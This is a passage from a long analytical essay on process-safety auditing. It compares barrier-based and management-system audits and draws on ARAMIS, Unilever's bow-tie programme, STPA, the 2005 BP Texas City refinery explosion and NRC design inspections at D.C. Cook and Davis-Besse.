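The project tried its methods at five sites in 2004. *Development Of Barrier-oriented Audit Protocols And Safety Culture Questionnaires* (Duijm, Andersen and colleagues, 2005) covers the Dutch and Danish trials of the audit and the questionnaire. The trials mainly helped the team build the method. According to Salvi and Debray, the trials made it possible to compare management styles and to propose minimum requirements as a fixed point for the scale. But they wrote in 2006 that the link between scores and barrier reliability "still needs to be worked out". The most useful result would be whether barriers with poor scores fail more often, but five sites are too few to show this.

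De Dianous and colleagues found problems with the questionnaire in particular. It produced one grade for the whole site, which could hide a weak maintenance department, but a single team might have too few people for separate statistics. The method also treated culture and formal management as independent influences, though the researchers knew they were connected. For the technical barriers on the chlorine dioxide reactor, the audit found no reason to lower the assumed reliability.

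Guldenmund and colleagues consider their audit more concrete and clearer than many others because the auditors work with real accident scenarios and the barriers in them. They also see this focus as a limitation, because it means the audit does not cover the full safety management system.

An audit built on a bow-tie diagram can leave out matters that affect safety. At one site, Le Coze and Dupré found that recent corporate audits had missed a new director with a different way of making decisions, the replacement of an experienced safety manager and a change in the use of contractors. Those audits missed the changes because they examined each part of the management system separately. A barrier audit might have noticed the effect on a particular valve, but the bow-tie diagram would not have led auditors to the new director. ARAMIS did ask auditors to assess how an organisation handles change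 and learns from incidents, but it kept that part qualitative because nobody could sensibly predict an organisation's future behaviour in numbers.

Duijm later came to find the approach rather abstract. Its developers had assumed that outside auditors can only make spot checks, so they looked for a way to generalize from those checks to all the barriers. An analyst who works at the plant knows much more and can link a barrier directly to its own inspection plan, the skills its operator needs and the procedure for its alarm. Duijm added such links to his software and considers them important for showing the authorities that a company has protected a given barrier. He thinks a measure's generic category matters less for this purpose.

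Suppose a plant has two relief valves of the same type, and staff test one on schedule but have left the other out of the maintenance plan. The ARAMIS formula gives both valves the same maintenance rating, whereas a diagram with specific measures would show a test plan under one valve and nothing under the other. ARAMIS therefore examines barriers concretely but draws general conclusions, so it falls between a deep audit and a broad review. The specific measures are better evidence about each valve, as long as somebody checks that staff carry them out, but they provide no estimate for a barrier nobody has examined.

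Schmitz, Reniers and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting major hazard accidents in the process industry based on organizational factors*, studied the ammonia plants of OCI Nitrogen in the Netherlands. They propose audits that check compliance but concentrate on the management processes behind the barriers against major accidents. They warn that a plant can have no backlog of inspections and still inspect too rarely, and give an example much like the valve tests at Valemon. They also argue that information about these management processes could have prevented a past near-accident, but they chose the relevant information after they knew what had gone wrong.

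### Bow-tie audits at Unilever

Unilever has major-accident hazards, though most people would not expect them at a company that makes food, detergents and toiletries. Its ice-cream factories use ammonia for refrigeration, its detergent plants produce sulphur trioxide, and it fills aerosol cans with flammable gas. After the Buncefield and Deepwater Horizon disasters, its board wanted to know how exposed the company was to major accidents. Anderson, Caulfield and three colleagues (2016) describe the resulting programme in *The Use of Bow Ties in Process Safety Auditing*. Four of the five worked for the consultancy ERM, which ran the audits with Unilever, and the fifth was a Unilever manager.

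The auditors prepare draft bow-ties from information the site sends in advance. They spend the first day discussing this information and walking round the plant. On the second day, they correct the diagrams with staff from operations, engineering, maintenance and safety, and discuss how strong each barrier is. Over the next two days, they look for evidence in interviews and records that the barriers exist and work. On the fifth day, they present their findings, sorted by severity and by the twenty elements of Unilever's process safety standard.

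Under the wider programme, Unilever set its own threshold for ammonia refrigeration at 4.5 tonnes, compared with 50 under Seveso, so smaller installations came under closer control. Every high- and medium-hazard site received a trained process safety specialist, and the directors of these sites also received training. The audits became partly a form of teaching, and Unilever now calls them "technical visits". *An Approach to Improve Process Safety Management Audits* (2017), a conference talk, recommends a similar combination of bow-ties and conventional auditing.

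It is harder to say whether the plants became safer. Anderson and colleagues report greater awareness and consistency, but they give no figures for failed barriers, completed repairs or accidents. When they wrote, return visits to check the repairs were still being planned. They all also had an interest in the programme's success.

A bow-tie shows auditors where to look, but a deep audit still requires them to test a valve or time an operator's response. In the Unilever format, much of the evidence comes from interviews and records, and auditors have five days to cover several top events and twenty management elements. Anderson and colleagues give "Maintenance and Inspection of Process Equipment" as a typical barrier, though under the usual rules maintenance only supports barriers. Later in the same paper, they criticise companies that put such items on a diagram without considering how effective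 they are.

### What the diagram leaves out

If a diagram shows a barrier that is weak or missing in practice, an audit can correct it, because the auditor goes to look for the barrier. Omissions are harder to correct, because nobody audits a barrier that isn't on the diagram or asks whether a cause that isn't there needs one. At Unilever, the auditors help draw the diagram they test, so anything they overlook in the workshop is likely to stay overlooked for the rest of the week.

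ARAMIS has several defences against this. The generic fault trees list causes that analysts might forget, and the rule about keeping inactive causes preserves what earlier analysts knew. The project also wrote a separate protocol for auditing how a company identifies its hazards. These defences work best for familiar accidents, since the generic trees contain the most commonly observed causes and help least with causes that nobody has seen yet.

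Barriers that appear separate on an ordinary bow-tie diagram may share a cause of failure that the diagram does not show. Suppose that two barriers each fail once in 100 demands. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 10,000 demands. If one in ten of each barrier's failures comes from something that disables both, such as a power cut or a technician who makes the same mistake on both, they fail together about once in 900 demands.

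Defenders can answer that an audit is a good way to find such links. An auditor who has traced one barrier to its power supply, sensor and maintenance team can check whether the next barrier depends on the same ones. The ARAMIS formula also captures part of the problem, since poor management raises the failure probability of many barriers at once. But it then multiplies these probabilities as if the failures were otherwise independent. In 2017 Duijm still saw a need to better understand how management can make several barriers fail together.

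The third complaint is that bow-ties are static and linear. Duijm points out that ordinary bow-ties often do not show the order in which barriers act, so a shutdown system that responds within seconds may appear next to an inspection that staff do once a year. His own diagrams fix the order and require the analyst to state what happens if each barrier succeeds or fails. A barrier that succeeds can also cause a new problem. In an example from de Dianous and Fiévez, a safety valve opens and keeps a vessel from bursting but releases some of the contents. They treat this release as a different top event with its own consequences.

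A company can solve the problem of order with a better drawing, and can deal with change by updating the diagram after each modification. Neither helps much when people and equipment keep reacting to one another. At Buncefield, the flow from the pipeline rose while the supervisors were working with old information. This can be drawn as a cause on the left of a bow-tie, but the line does not show why the supervisors had come to be wrong about the state of the tank.

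### Control loops instead of barriers

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, starts from that kind of problem. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from the idea that accidents result from inadequate control, which can occur even when every component works as designed. Analysts first name the losses and hazards they want to prevent, then draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person or a computer, acts on a process and uses feedback to maintain a picture of the process's state.

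For a petrol tank, the supervisor is a controller, closing the inlet valve is a control action, and the level gauge provides feedback. Analysts using STPA ask how each action could be unsafe. The supervisor might not close the valve when the tank is full, or might close it too late. Closing it might be dangerous, for example if the sudden stop damages the pipeline. The supervisor might also stop closing the valve too soon, leaving it partly open. The analysts then look for the reasons each of these could happen. The gauge may be stuck, or the pipeline's operator may have raised the flow without telling anyone. In the second case no equipment has failed, so someone looking only for broken barriers could easily miss it.

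The same method applies to the organisation around the tank. Managers control a maintenance contractor through instructions and get feedback from the contractor's test reports. An analyst would ask whether managers could tell from these reports that a test had left the switch disabled. At Buncefield they apparently could not. This question is easy to think of after the accident, so it does not prove that STPA would have prevented the explosion.

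STPA can also be incomplete, because analysts cannot examine a control loop that they have not drawn. It does not produce failure probabilities or establish whether a given valve works today, and its lists of unsafe actions and the reasons for them can grow too long for a five-day visit. It is mainly useful to an auditor for deciding what to examine. In the tank example, an auditor with a bow-tie would test the gauge and the valve, and one who also used STPA would check the telephone call from the pipeline's operator when the flow changes.

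## Texas City: management-system audits before the 2005 refinery explosion

Between 2001 and early 2005, auditors, consultants and managers reviewed safety at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, at least eight times. Most of these reviews were broad, and several produced warnings of serious trouble. On 23 March 2005 an explosion at the refinery killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), BP's auditors had already identified many of the weaknesses that contributed to the explosion but had missed others, including a broken alarm on the tower where the accident began.

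### An overfilled tower

The 52-metre tower separated raffinate, a liquid used in making petrol, into a light and a heavy part. The startup procedure called for about two metres of liquid at the bottom. Operators were restarting the tower after a month of maintenance, and they pumped liquid in for more than three hours without letting any out.

A transmitter showed the control room the liquid level in the tower, but it could measure only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. It triggered a first alarm at 2.3 metres. A separate switch was supposed to trigger a second at 2.4 metres, and a sight glass was supposed to let people outside see the level. The first alarm sounded at 3.09 in the morning and stayed on until the explosion. The second never sounded, and the sight glass was too dirty to read. At 1.04 in the afternoon the liquid stood at 48 metres, while the transmitter showed 2.4 metres and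 falling.

Ten minutes later liquid ran into the pipe at the top of the tower, and the rising pressure opened three relief valves. The valves sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel whose stack opened into the air. The full tower held about 586 cubic metres, but the drum and stack together could hold only about 86. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and an idling diesel truck probably ignited the vapour. All the dead were in or near temporary office trailers, the closest 37 metres from the drum. A drum large enough for the liquid, connected to a flare to burn the gas, would have been a much better barrier on the right-hand side of the bow-tie.

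### What the reviews found

The table gives the main reviews of the refinery that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes.

| Review | Subject | Main findings | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process safety audit, 2001 | Management systems across the refinery | Safety recommendations open since 1993; outdated operating procedures; changes made without a safety review | In 2004 auditors again found overdue actions and changes made before approval |
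| Study for the site director, 2002 | Equipment, training, safety and economics | More than 80 hydrocarbon releases in two years; overdue inspections | Managers put money mainly into tanks, docks and utilities; nobody carried out the recommended study of the process units |
| Maintenance self-assessment, 2003 | Maintenance and reliability | The part of the refinery containing the tower fell below the minimum in 22 of 24 categories | In 2004 managers adopted a goal of cutting maintenance spending by 25 per cent |
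| Health, safety and environment audit, September 2003 | BP's group-wide safety policy | Equipment in poor condition; budgets too small for known risks; overdue actions tolerated | A compliance programme aimed largely at workers' behaviour |
| Process safety audit, March 2004 | Management systems across the refinery | No design calculations for many relief valves, a problem known for about ten years | The review of relief valves in the tower's unit was still unfinished when the explosion happened |
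| Survey by the consultants Telos, January 2005 | Safety culture, from 1,080 questionnaires and 112 interviews | Exceptional fear of a catastrophe; too few staff; a tendency to tick boxes | Managers accepted the findings and sent supervisors a summary six days before the explosion |

The process safety audits of 2001 and 2004 are the clearest examples of a broad review. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires companies to audit their compliance with its process safety rules every three years. BP staffed these audits with experienced employees from its other sites, who had one week to cover a refinery with 29 refining units and four chemical units. They sampled the units, concentrated on management systems, and did little to verify what people actually did.

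Before the explosion, OSHA had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at the refinery, in 1998. Its other visits followed accidents, complaints or referrals. When it inspected the site afterwards, it found more than 300 wilful violations.

### Missed faults and neglected findings

After the explosion, BP appointed an outside panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety at its five American refineries. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, was a member. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, did not try to establish the cause of the explosion. It mainly criticised BP's audits for concentrating on compliance and on verifying that legally required management systems were in place. The panel saw little sign that BP used the audits to check whether those systems made the refineries safe. It also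 criticised BP for being slow to complete corrective actions after audits, which was a problem for managers rather than auditors to fix.

The tower's alarm is an example of the first complaint. The 2004 auditors looked at hazard analyses, operating procedures and equipment maintenance in the tower's unit, yet none of their findings mentions that unit. This may be partly because BP's own documents gave them little reason to worry about it. The unit's hazard analyses did not include the possibility that an overfilled tower could send liquid out through the blowdown drum. A separate BP study in 2003 had listed the site's 80 largest accident risks, which included neither this unit nor any blowdown drum.

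The relief valves are an example of the second complaint. A relief-valve study should have shown whether the drum could handle everything the valves might send to it, and OSHA's rules had required the underlying design information for years. The 2004 auditors reported that the refinery lacked this information for many valves and had known this for about ten years. The review for the tower's unit was due by 31 March 2005, eight days after the explosion.

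In other cases, BP responded to audits by addressing problems other than those the auditors had found. The first recommendation of the 2003 audit was to end a culture that tolerated exceptions to safety standards, including overdue maintenance inspections and unaddressed major risks. These were mostly matters for management, but the refinery responded with a programme to make workers follow the rules. In March 2004, BP's internal auditors in London reviewed 35 audits from around the company and reported that business units did not understand or address major hazards, and that weak leadership was the most common problem, present in 28 units. The head of refining and marketing responded by telling managers to check compliance with BP's "Golden Rules", which dealt mainly with personal safety in tasks such as lifting and working at heights.

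Safety researchers such as Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae have warned that generic audit criteria can lead to corrective actions that do not address the actual problem. At Texas City the auditors' criteria were good enough to find serious problems, but the corrective actions still did not address them.

The way BP measured success helps to explain this. Its bonus scheme at the refinery gave half the weight to costs and a tenth to safety, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the rate of personal injuries. That rate was excellent, and it fell even as leaks became more frequent, because it mostly counts slips, falls and similar accidents. A BP vice-president told investigators that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates were improving. The refinery's process safety manager also reported that staff completed fewer process safety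 actions on time after 2003, when BP stopped counting them towards bonuses. The share completed on time fell from 95 per cent in 2002 to 79 per cent in 2004.

Even a high completion rate for safety actions would have been weak evidence that the tower was safe, because the rate doesn't show which actions are unfinished. A refinery could complete 95 of 100 actions and still not have done the relief-valve study.

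### Tracing the alarm in 2004

Suppose an auditor in late 2004 had chosen the second high-level alarm, which had its own switch, and followed it from its purpose to the operator's response. Records that investigators later recovered show roughly what the auditor would have found.

The unit's first hazard analysis, from 1993, listed the level instruments as a safeguard against overfilling the tower. A separate safety review of the relief system and the drum dismissed overfilling as not credible, partly because the tower had a level transmitter and an alarm. Yet the refinery had left these instruments off its list of critical instruments, so they received no priority in maintenance. An auditor could have found this contradiction by comparing the safety review with the list, without visiting the plant.

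The level at which the alarm should sound did not appear in the startup procedure, the control-room data or the training material, and the operators did not know it. Investigators had to calculate it after the accident. The switch therefore had no performance requirement to be tested against, and it also had no written test procedure.

The alarm's repair history would have been the most revealing record. In the two years before the explosion, staff reported several times that the alarm did not work, and they had probably made at least some of these reports by late 2004. A technician had replaced a part, but this did not fix the alarm. Further repairs were impossible because of leaks in the valves that should have isolated the switch from the tower. Yet the maintenance system listed several work orders for the alarm as closed, including one with no charge for labour or materials. The refinery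 allowed staff to close an order without finishing the job.

A reviewer who counted open work orders would have treated these repairs as done. A deep auditor could have noticed the repair that cost nothing, asked the technicians about it, or insisted on a test. When investigators took the switch apart, they found that its components were worn, misaligned and sticking.

To check the switch properly, a technician would also have needed the sight glass, the only way to see the true level. Operators said it had been dirty for years. Finding this would have led the auditor to the transmitter, which had a different fault. The transmitter measures how strongly the liquid lifts a submerged cylinder. Once liquid covers the cylinder, a higher level adds no lift, and the reading depends only on the liquid's density.

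Investigators found that the covered transmitter would read 100 per cent at a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705. Since lift is proportional to density, its reading at any other specific gravity *s* is roughly

reading = 100% × *s* / 0.705.

For cold raffinate, with a specific gravity of 0.67, this gives a reading of about 95 per cent. At the 149°C reached at the bottom of the tower, the specific gravity was about 0.55, which gives 78 per cent, the figure on the operator's screen at 1.04 p.m. Heating the liquid had made the reading fall while the tower filled. The transmitter's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower processed a different liquid, and it was in an engineer's office where technicians did not normally see it. An auditor who compared the sheet with the current process would have had good reason to order a new calibration.

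The auditor would also have needed to ask how staff tested an instrument, as the alarm on the blowdown drum shows. Unlike the tower's alarm, it was on the critical list, and technicians tested it every six months. They usually pushed its float up with a metal rod, which set off the alarm whether or not the float would rise in liquid. Investigators found a hole in the float and concluded that it had probably been there before the accident. Like the technicians at Buncefield, the staff tested the alarm on schedule without establishing that it would work.

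The last step in the trace is the operator's response, where the auditor would have found a problem that a new switch could not solve. Computer records cover 19 startups between April 2000 and the day of the explosion. Operators let the liquid rise above the first alarm's set-point 65 times and ran the tower for more than 50 hours with the alarm on. In 15 of the startups, the liquid rose beyond the range of the transmitter. Operators deliberately ran the level high because too little liquid could damage the furnace, and nobody had taught them that too much was dangerous. BP's documents set no upper limit for the level and did not explain what to do if it rose too high.

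Repairing the second alarm therefore probably would not have prevented the explosion by itself. The night shift filled the tower past both set-points on purpose, so the operators would probably have treated a second alarm like the first. But the day operator took the second alarm's silence as confirmation that the level had dropped. A working alarm would have helped there, because its continuous sound would have contradicted the transmitter's reading.

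The auditor's most useful conclusion would have been that the alarm was not an effective barrier even when it worked, because it depended on a response that nobody had defined and that operators had learned not to make. The obvious remedy was a device that automatically stopped the flow when the liquid level got too high. HSE had recommended one in 1997, after a similar overfilling led to an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales.

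### From the broken alarm to the budget

An auditor who stopped tracing at the alarm would have missed the blowdown drum, which turned an overfilled tower into a disaster, and why the drum was still there. Amoco, which owned the refinery until its merger with BP, had a standard that required sites to replace such drums when they made major modifications. In 1993 it considered a project that would have removed them all, but rejected it because it would have cost $400 million.

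BP had a cheaper opportunity in 2002, when engineers designing a flare for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make its pipe large enough to serve the tower's unit as well. The refinery manager chose a smaller pipe, which would save $150,000, and wrote that staff should "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases." Later that year another team considered connecting the drum to a flare to reduce benzene emissions. It rejected the idea because the relief-valve study, which budget cuts had delayed, was out of date.

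To find these decisions, the auditor would have had to continue past the top event and ask where the liquid would go if the alarm failed, and who had refused the money for a better system. The maintenance side of the trace also leads to managers, because leaking isolation valves are repaired during planned shutdowns, and managers decide how long a shutdown lasts and how much it may cost. After the merger, BP told its refineries to cut their cash costs by 25 per cent, and Texas City nearly did so. In late 2004 executives demanded another 25 per cent cut, this time in capital spending, and the refinery's manager won back less than half of it.

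In 2002 a BP executive asked how the site had got into such a poor state, and the broad review that followed clearly linked the condition of the equipment to a decade of reduced maintenance spending. This link would have been hard to establish by examining a single switch.

Managers might not have acted on a more specific finding either. A deep audit can identify a particular broken part, which is harder to misunderstand than a general warning, but operators at Texas City had already done this. In the weeks before the startup, they reported that the transmitter and the sight glass needed repair and that a pressure-control valve did not work. Supervisors knew about all three faults and went ahead with the startup. On the day before the explosion, a supervisor told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was no time, and then initialled the form to show that the checks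 were complete.

### Judging audits by the accident

There is a good case for the management-system audits at Texas City. In a few years they accurately identified the refinery's main problems, which were old equipment, overdue repairs and too little money. These problems affected every unit, and the explosion was one of several serious accidents there in 2004 and 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the underlying causes were organisational and that fixing only the technical faults would leave the refinery open to other accidents. OSHA had learned from 40 trial inspections of chemical plants in the 1980s that inspectors need to examine both physical conditions and management systems.

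Hindsight also makes the deep audit look better than it would have looked in 2004. The imaginary auditor chose the right alarm because everyone now knows which one mattered. A real auditor who picked one of the 29 refining units at random would have had about a 3 per cent chance of choosing the right one, and that unit had many other safeguards to examine. The drum alone took the discharge from 58 relief valves. Earlier incidents could have improved the odds, since the drum had released flammable material several times and another tower in the unit had overfilled in 1994. But BP had investigated only three of the eight serious incidents involving the drum between 1994 and 2004, so an auditor would have had to reconstruct much of this history.

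Le Coze and Dupré say the debate over whether accidents in complex systems are inevitable remains unsettled partly because of the "retrospective fallacy". Once an accident has happened, the warnings before it stand out from all the others. Judging audits only at sites that later exploded has the same effect. In December 2005 a tower at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled during a startup after a new level transmitter failed. Two pressure gauges that might have revealed the problem were also out of order. Liquid reached the fuel gas system and flames shot out of two furnaces, but the accident was far less severe than the Texas City explosion. An auditor who had overlooked those instruments would have made much the same mistake as the auditors at Texas City, but the mistake would have been far less likely to appear in an accident report.

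## D.C. Cook and Davis-Besse: nuclear inspections of one safety system

Nobody traced the alarm at Texas City before the explosion, so one can only estimate what a deep audit there would have achieved. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, has carried out many such audits. In 1997 one of its teams examined emergency cooling at D.C. Cook, a plant in Michigan with good ratings, and the owner shut down both reactors. In 2000 another team examined a cooling system at Davis-Besse in Ohio and found only minor problems. Less than two years later, severe corrosion was found in a part of the reactor that the team had not examined.

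### How the NRC inspects one system

Most safety systems at a nuclear plant stand idle until something goes wrong, so years of smooth operation are weak evidence that they work. This became clear at Davis-Besse in June 1985, when the plant lost the normal supply of water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. An auxiliary system was supposed to take over, with two pumps and a pair of valves meant to back each other up. According to the NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), an operator made an error, both valves malfunctioned, and both pumps tripped because they ran too fast. The steam generators had almost boiled dry before operators, some of them working outside the control room, restored the water.

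In the late 1980s, NRC teams found that some owners were losing track of their plants' design basis, which is the functions each system must perform and the values its designers relied on, such as the maximum cooling water temperature. Engineers who do not know these values can replace a pump or rewrite a procedure without realising that the system would no longer work as required in an accident. In a Safety System Functional Inspection, a team therefore checks whether one system could still do what its design basis requires.

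The NRC began to use these inspections widely in 1987. *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2000 NRC study, shows that owners reported between 155 and 184 design-basis issues a year from 1985 to 1987 and about 250 a year in 1988 and 1989. The NRC also developed versions of the inspection for particular systems. Between 1990 and 1993, it carried out 75 inspections of electrical distribution systems, which led to the discovery of 620 issues.

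For a series of inspections that began in 1997, the NRC chose plants based on their engineering ratings, age, the state of their design records, and what regional inspectors had noticed on other visits. It chose systems based on the plant's risk analysis and its earlier experience with the system. The team at Davis-Besse in 2000 said it chose its system because the system ranked high in the risk analysis, engineers had recently made significant changes to it, the NRC had not reviewed it lately, and several other systems depended on it. An auditor who uses such criteria should do better than one who picks a refining unit at random.

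The team then follows the system from design to operation, as in other deep audits, but spends much of its time on calculations. Its mechanical and electrical engineers check the assumptions behind the design and compare the pipes and cables with the drawings. They also check whether the routine tests resemble accident conditions, and whether the operators could carry out the actions assumed in the calculations in the time available.

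### Sixteen design inspections

*Containment Design Flaw at DC Cook Nuclear Plant* (Lochbaum, 2018) traces the best-known series of these inspections to August 1995, when an engineer and a campaign group petitioned the NRC about the handling of used fuel at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. The NRC confirmed the allegations and found similar problems at the owner's other reactors. In October 1996, the NRC asked every U.S. nuclear plant owner to explain under oath how it kept its plants within their design basis.

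As well as using the answers, the NRC formed three inspection teams, each with an NRC leader and five engineers hired from firms that design power plants. By 1 May 1998 the teams had completed 16 inspections, which the NRC's *Information Notice No. 98-22* (1998) summarises. They used the procedure for Safety System Functional Inspections but concentrated on its sections about engineering design and configuration control (keeping the plant, its drawings and its calculations consistent with one another).

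Many of the errors were easy to see once somebody looked for them. Engineers at the Cooper plant had calculated how hot a pump room would get assuming that only one of its two pumps was running. Engineers at three other plants had started from the room's normal temperature instead of the highest they expected. At H.B. Robinson, the control cables for all three safety injection pumps ran through the same conduit, so damage in one place could have disabled all three. Check valves should let water through in one direction only, but staff at some plants tested only that water flowed forwards, not that the valves blocked it in reverse.

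At five plants the teams found errors in the calculations for a critical step after a pipe break, when emergency pumps switch from drawing water from a storage tank to drawing it from the floor of the reactor building. Engineers had made wrong assumptions about how fast valves move, how fast operators respond or how accurate instruments are. At Wolf Creek they had not accounted for how temperature and dissolved boron change the water's density, which affects the tank's level reading. A similar effect had misled operators at Texas City. At Three Mile Island, the owner declared two safety systems inoperable because of such errors.

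The NRC traced many of the faults to the boundaries between systems and between engineering disciplines. Engineers revised one calculation without checking the others that depended on it, or changed a procedure without checking the calculation behind it. Norway's regulator has also learned to expect faults at these boundaries.

The number of findings is a poor measure of how much danger the teams removed. In 1997 American plants reported 563 design-basis issues from all sources, and analysts for the NRC study ranked 449 of them by risk. They left out issues about earthquakes and fires because the methods for ranking them were too uncertain. They judged that 78 per cent of the ranked issues carried minimal risk or none, and some concerned only missing documents. They estimated that only three of the 563 had a one-in-a-million or greater chance of leading to reactor core damage. But American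 plants had only five events that serious from any cause in 1997, so design-basis issues played a part in most of them.

It is also difficult to show that deeper inspection caused the findings. Among plants that reported more than five issues between 1995 and 1997, the number of issues correlated strongly with the hours the NRC spent on engineering inspections (*r* = 0.73). Inspection may partly explain this, since inspectors find faults and owners look harder when they expect a visit. But the NRC sends more inspectors to plants where it already suspects trouble, which would produce a correlation even if inspectors found nothing new. The correlation also excludes plants with few issues, where long inspections might have found little.

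There was no control group, and the evidence from plants that reported no design-basis issues is inconclusive. Of the 20 such plants in 1997, 13 had received less than the median number of engineering inspection hours, compared with about ten expected by chance. Four of the 20 had received a comprehensive design inspection that year, although the inspection teams had left some possible issues open for further review.

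### The sump at D.C. Cook

D.C. Cook's two reactors, which belong to American Electric Power (AEP), began commercial operation in 1975 and 1978. Each stands in a containment, a sealed building meant to hold back radioactive material after an accident. These containments are an unusual type that holds more than 1,100 tonnes of ice in baskets. If a pipe breaks, hot water escapes from the reactor and turns to steam, which condenses as it rises through the ice. This limits the pressure in the building.

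Emergency pumps meanwhile replace the water that the reactor is losing. They first draw it from a storage tank. Before the tank is empty, operators switch the pumps to the active sump, a low area of the containment where the condensed steam, melted ice and spilt water should have collected. The pumps then recirculate this water.

In August 1997 one of the NRC's design teams found that some of this water might not reach the sump in time. Lochbaum explains that part of it would run into the space between the outer wall and an inner wall, and part into the cavity around the reactor. Water in the outer space had to rise nearly 6.4 metres before it could flow through a hole into the active sump, and water in the cavity had to rise even higher. A large break would produce enough steam and melted ice to fill both spaces and the sump long before the tank ran out. After a small break, in a pipe less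 than about five centimetres across, the tank might empty first. The pumps could then lose their supply, and the core might overheat and melt.

To find this problem, somebody had to trace the water's path through the drawings and compare how fast the sump filled with how fast the tank emptied. Routine tests could not reveal it, since nobody can break a pipe and flood the building to see where the water goes. Maintenance records could not reveal it either, because nothing was broken. Anyone who assumed that a plant able to survive the largest break could survive a smaller one would also have missed it.

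A second error could have made the shortage worse. AEP had not properly allowed for inaccuracies in the storage tank's instruments, which could show less water than the tank held. Operators who trusted those readings might have switched to the sump too early, according to the NRC's post-inspection assessment, *Donald C. Cook Nuclear Power Plant* (1998).

Lochbaum wrote his account for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that had petitioned the NRC to keep the plant shut. The NRC said, more cautiously, that AEP could not demonstrate that enough water would drain into the active sump. AEP declared the emergency core cooling and containment spray systems inoperable and shut down both reactors on 9 September 1997. It later fixed the drainage by drilling holes low in the walls.

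### What the good ratings measured

On 30 November 1998, with both reactors still shut, the Commission that heads the NRC held a public meeting to ask why nobody had found the problems sooner. The transcript is the NRC's *Briefing on D.C. Cook Nuclear Power Plant* (1998). AEP's chairman, Linn Draper, said the plant had generally received good ratings from the NRC and strong ones from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own evaluator. He thought years of successful operation had made the company insular and somewhat overconfident.

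The NRC's ratings came from a broad review called the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance (SALP). A board of NRC managers periodically used the findings of many inspections to grade each plant in four areas: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support, which included radiation protection and security. Before the 1997 inspection, the NRC had rated engineering at Cook as good for two assessment periods in a row.

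NRC officials told the Commission that these ratings were narrower than they sounded, because under "engineering" inspectors had mainly looked at how well engineers supported the daily running of the plant. The design team's findings mostly concerned systems that the plant does not need for making electricity. When the chairman, Shirley Jackson, asked whether the inspection programme had been effective in the areas it covered, an official agreed that it had.

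That defence is fair for operations. In the mid-1990s, the regional office had noticed problems in how staff ran the plant, and by 1997 its inspectors had confirmed an improvement. SALP reports had rated engineering as good overall but had also recorded weaknesses in how engineers used and understood the design basis. Because of these concerns, the region had the design team sent to Cook rather than another site and brought its visit forward from late 1997. The broad review therefore helped to choose the target of the deep audit, although its rating did not show how serious the problem was.

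The ratings also affected later inspections, because the NRC used SALP results to decide where to send its inspectors. A well-rated plant could therefore expect less attention. The NRC study found that most plants with many design-basis issues in 1997 had earlier received favourable engineering ratings, and that some of these ratings apparently reflected limited inspection. The next rating often fell after a team had examined the design in detail. At Cook, the first SALP report after the design inspection rated engineering Category 3, a grade below the "good" given to the other three areas.

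AEP's reply to the October 1996 letter shows how much a review of programmes can miss. NRC officials did a desk review of the reply and judged it good, though not superior. AEP had based its confidence mainly on the strength of its design-control programmes, though it also cited detailed inspections it had carried out itself. By 1998 the officials considered the programmes good but, in many cases, poorly implemented. Jackson said of such reviews that programmes should be judged by what they do.

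An inspection of intermediate depth had not been enough either. In December 1996 the regional office, helped by hired design engineers, inspected two of Cook's emergency cooling systems. The inspection covered operations, maintenance and engineering, and went deeper than a routine visit but not as deep as a Safety System Functional Inspection. It found some design issues with the charging pumps, while inspections of the same kind had produced more substantial findings at certain other plants. Eight months later the design team found the problems that led to the shutdown. Both inspections covered emergency cooling at the same plant, which makes the comparison better than one between different plants, but it is still imperfect because the inspections differed in team members and questions as well as in depth.

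Deep inspections can also be unwelcome. Lochbaum reports that Frank Gillespie, who managed the inspections for the NRC, recalled a senior manager yelling, "We didn't send teams out there to find safety problems!" The story is second-hand and the manager is unnamed, but it suggests that inspectors may get little thanks for finding a serious fault.

### The self-inspection of 1987

AEP had commissioned its own deep audit ten years before the shutdown. In July and August 1987, eight contractors examined Cook's auxiliary feedwater system, which has the same purpose as the one that failed at Davis-Besse in 1985. They found that one battery was too small for its lowest design temperature, and that an error in the data for a pump motor had led to a wrong relay setting. They also warned that one type of fault in the electrical panels could disable several circuits.

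Two of the findings applied beyond this system. The contractors reported that engineers ignored instrument errors when they calculated the settings for alarms and controls, and that AEP needed to improve how it prepared and checked design calculations. In the NRC's *Report No. 50-315/89008(DRS); 50-316/89008(DRS)* (1989), an inspector who followed up the work in early 1989 praised the audit's scope and AEP's response. AEP had improved the heating of some battery rooms, recalculated the size of the batteries and studied the protective relays in several electrical systems.

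The inspector nevertheless concluded that AEP's control of design was still inadequate. For example, AEP had begun to study the accuracy of its instruments but had not written down its criteria or method. AEP told the NRC that its next in-depth evaluation would cover design control. In 1997 the design team again found that AEP had not properly allowed for instrument errors, this time on the storage tank for emergency cooling.

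The 1987 audit had therefore found the same kind of weakness in a different system. AEP corrected many of the individual faults without fixing the process that produced them, much as BP responded to its Texas City audits without dealing with their main findings. AEP later gave assurances that it had carried out deep inspections of its own, but a reader could tell whether the design was under control only by reading what the inspectors found and checking what AEP did about it.

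### From the sump to the ice

The shutdown led to a much longer list of problems. In September 1997 an NRC inspector walking through the containment noticed fibrous insulation in a cable tray. The insulation could have come loose in an accident and blocked the sump. AEP's staff had inspected the same building several times without noticing the insulation. Officials told the NRC Commission that the inspector happened to be familiar with the problem.

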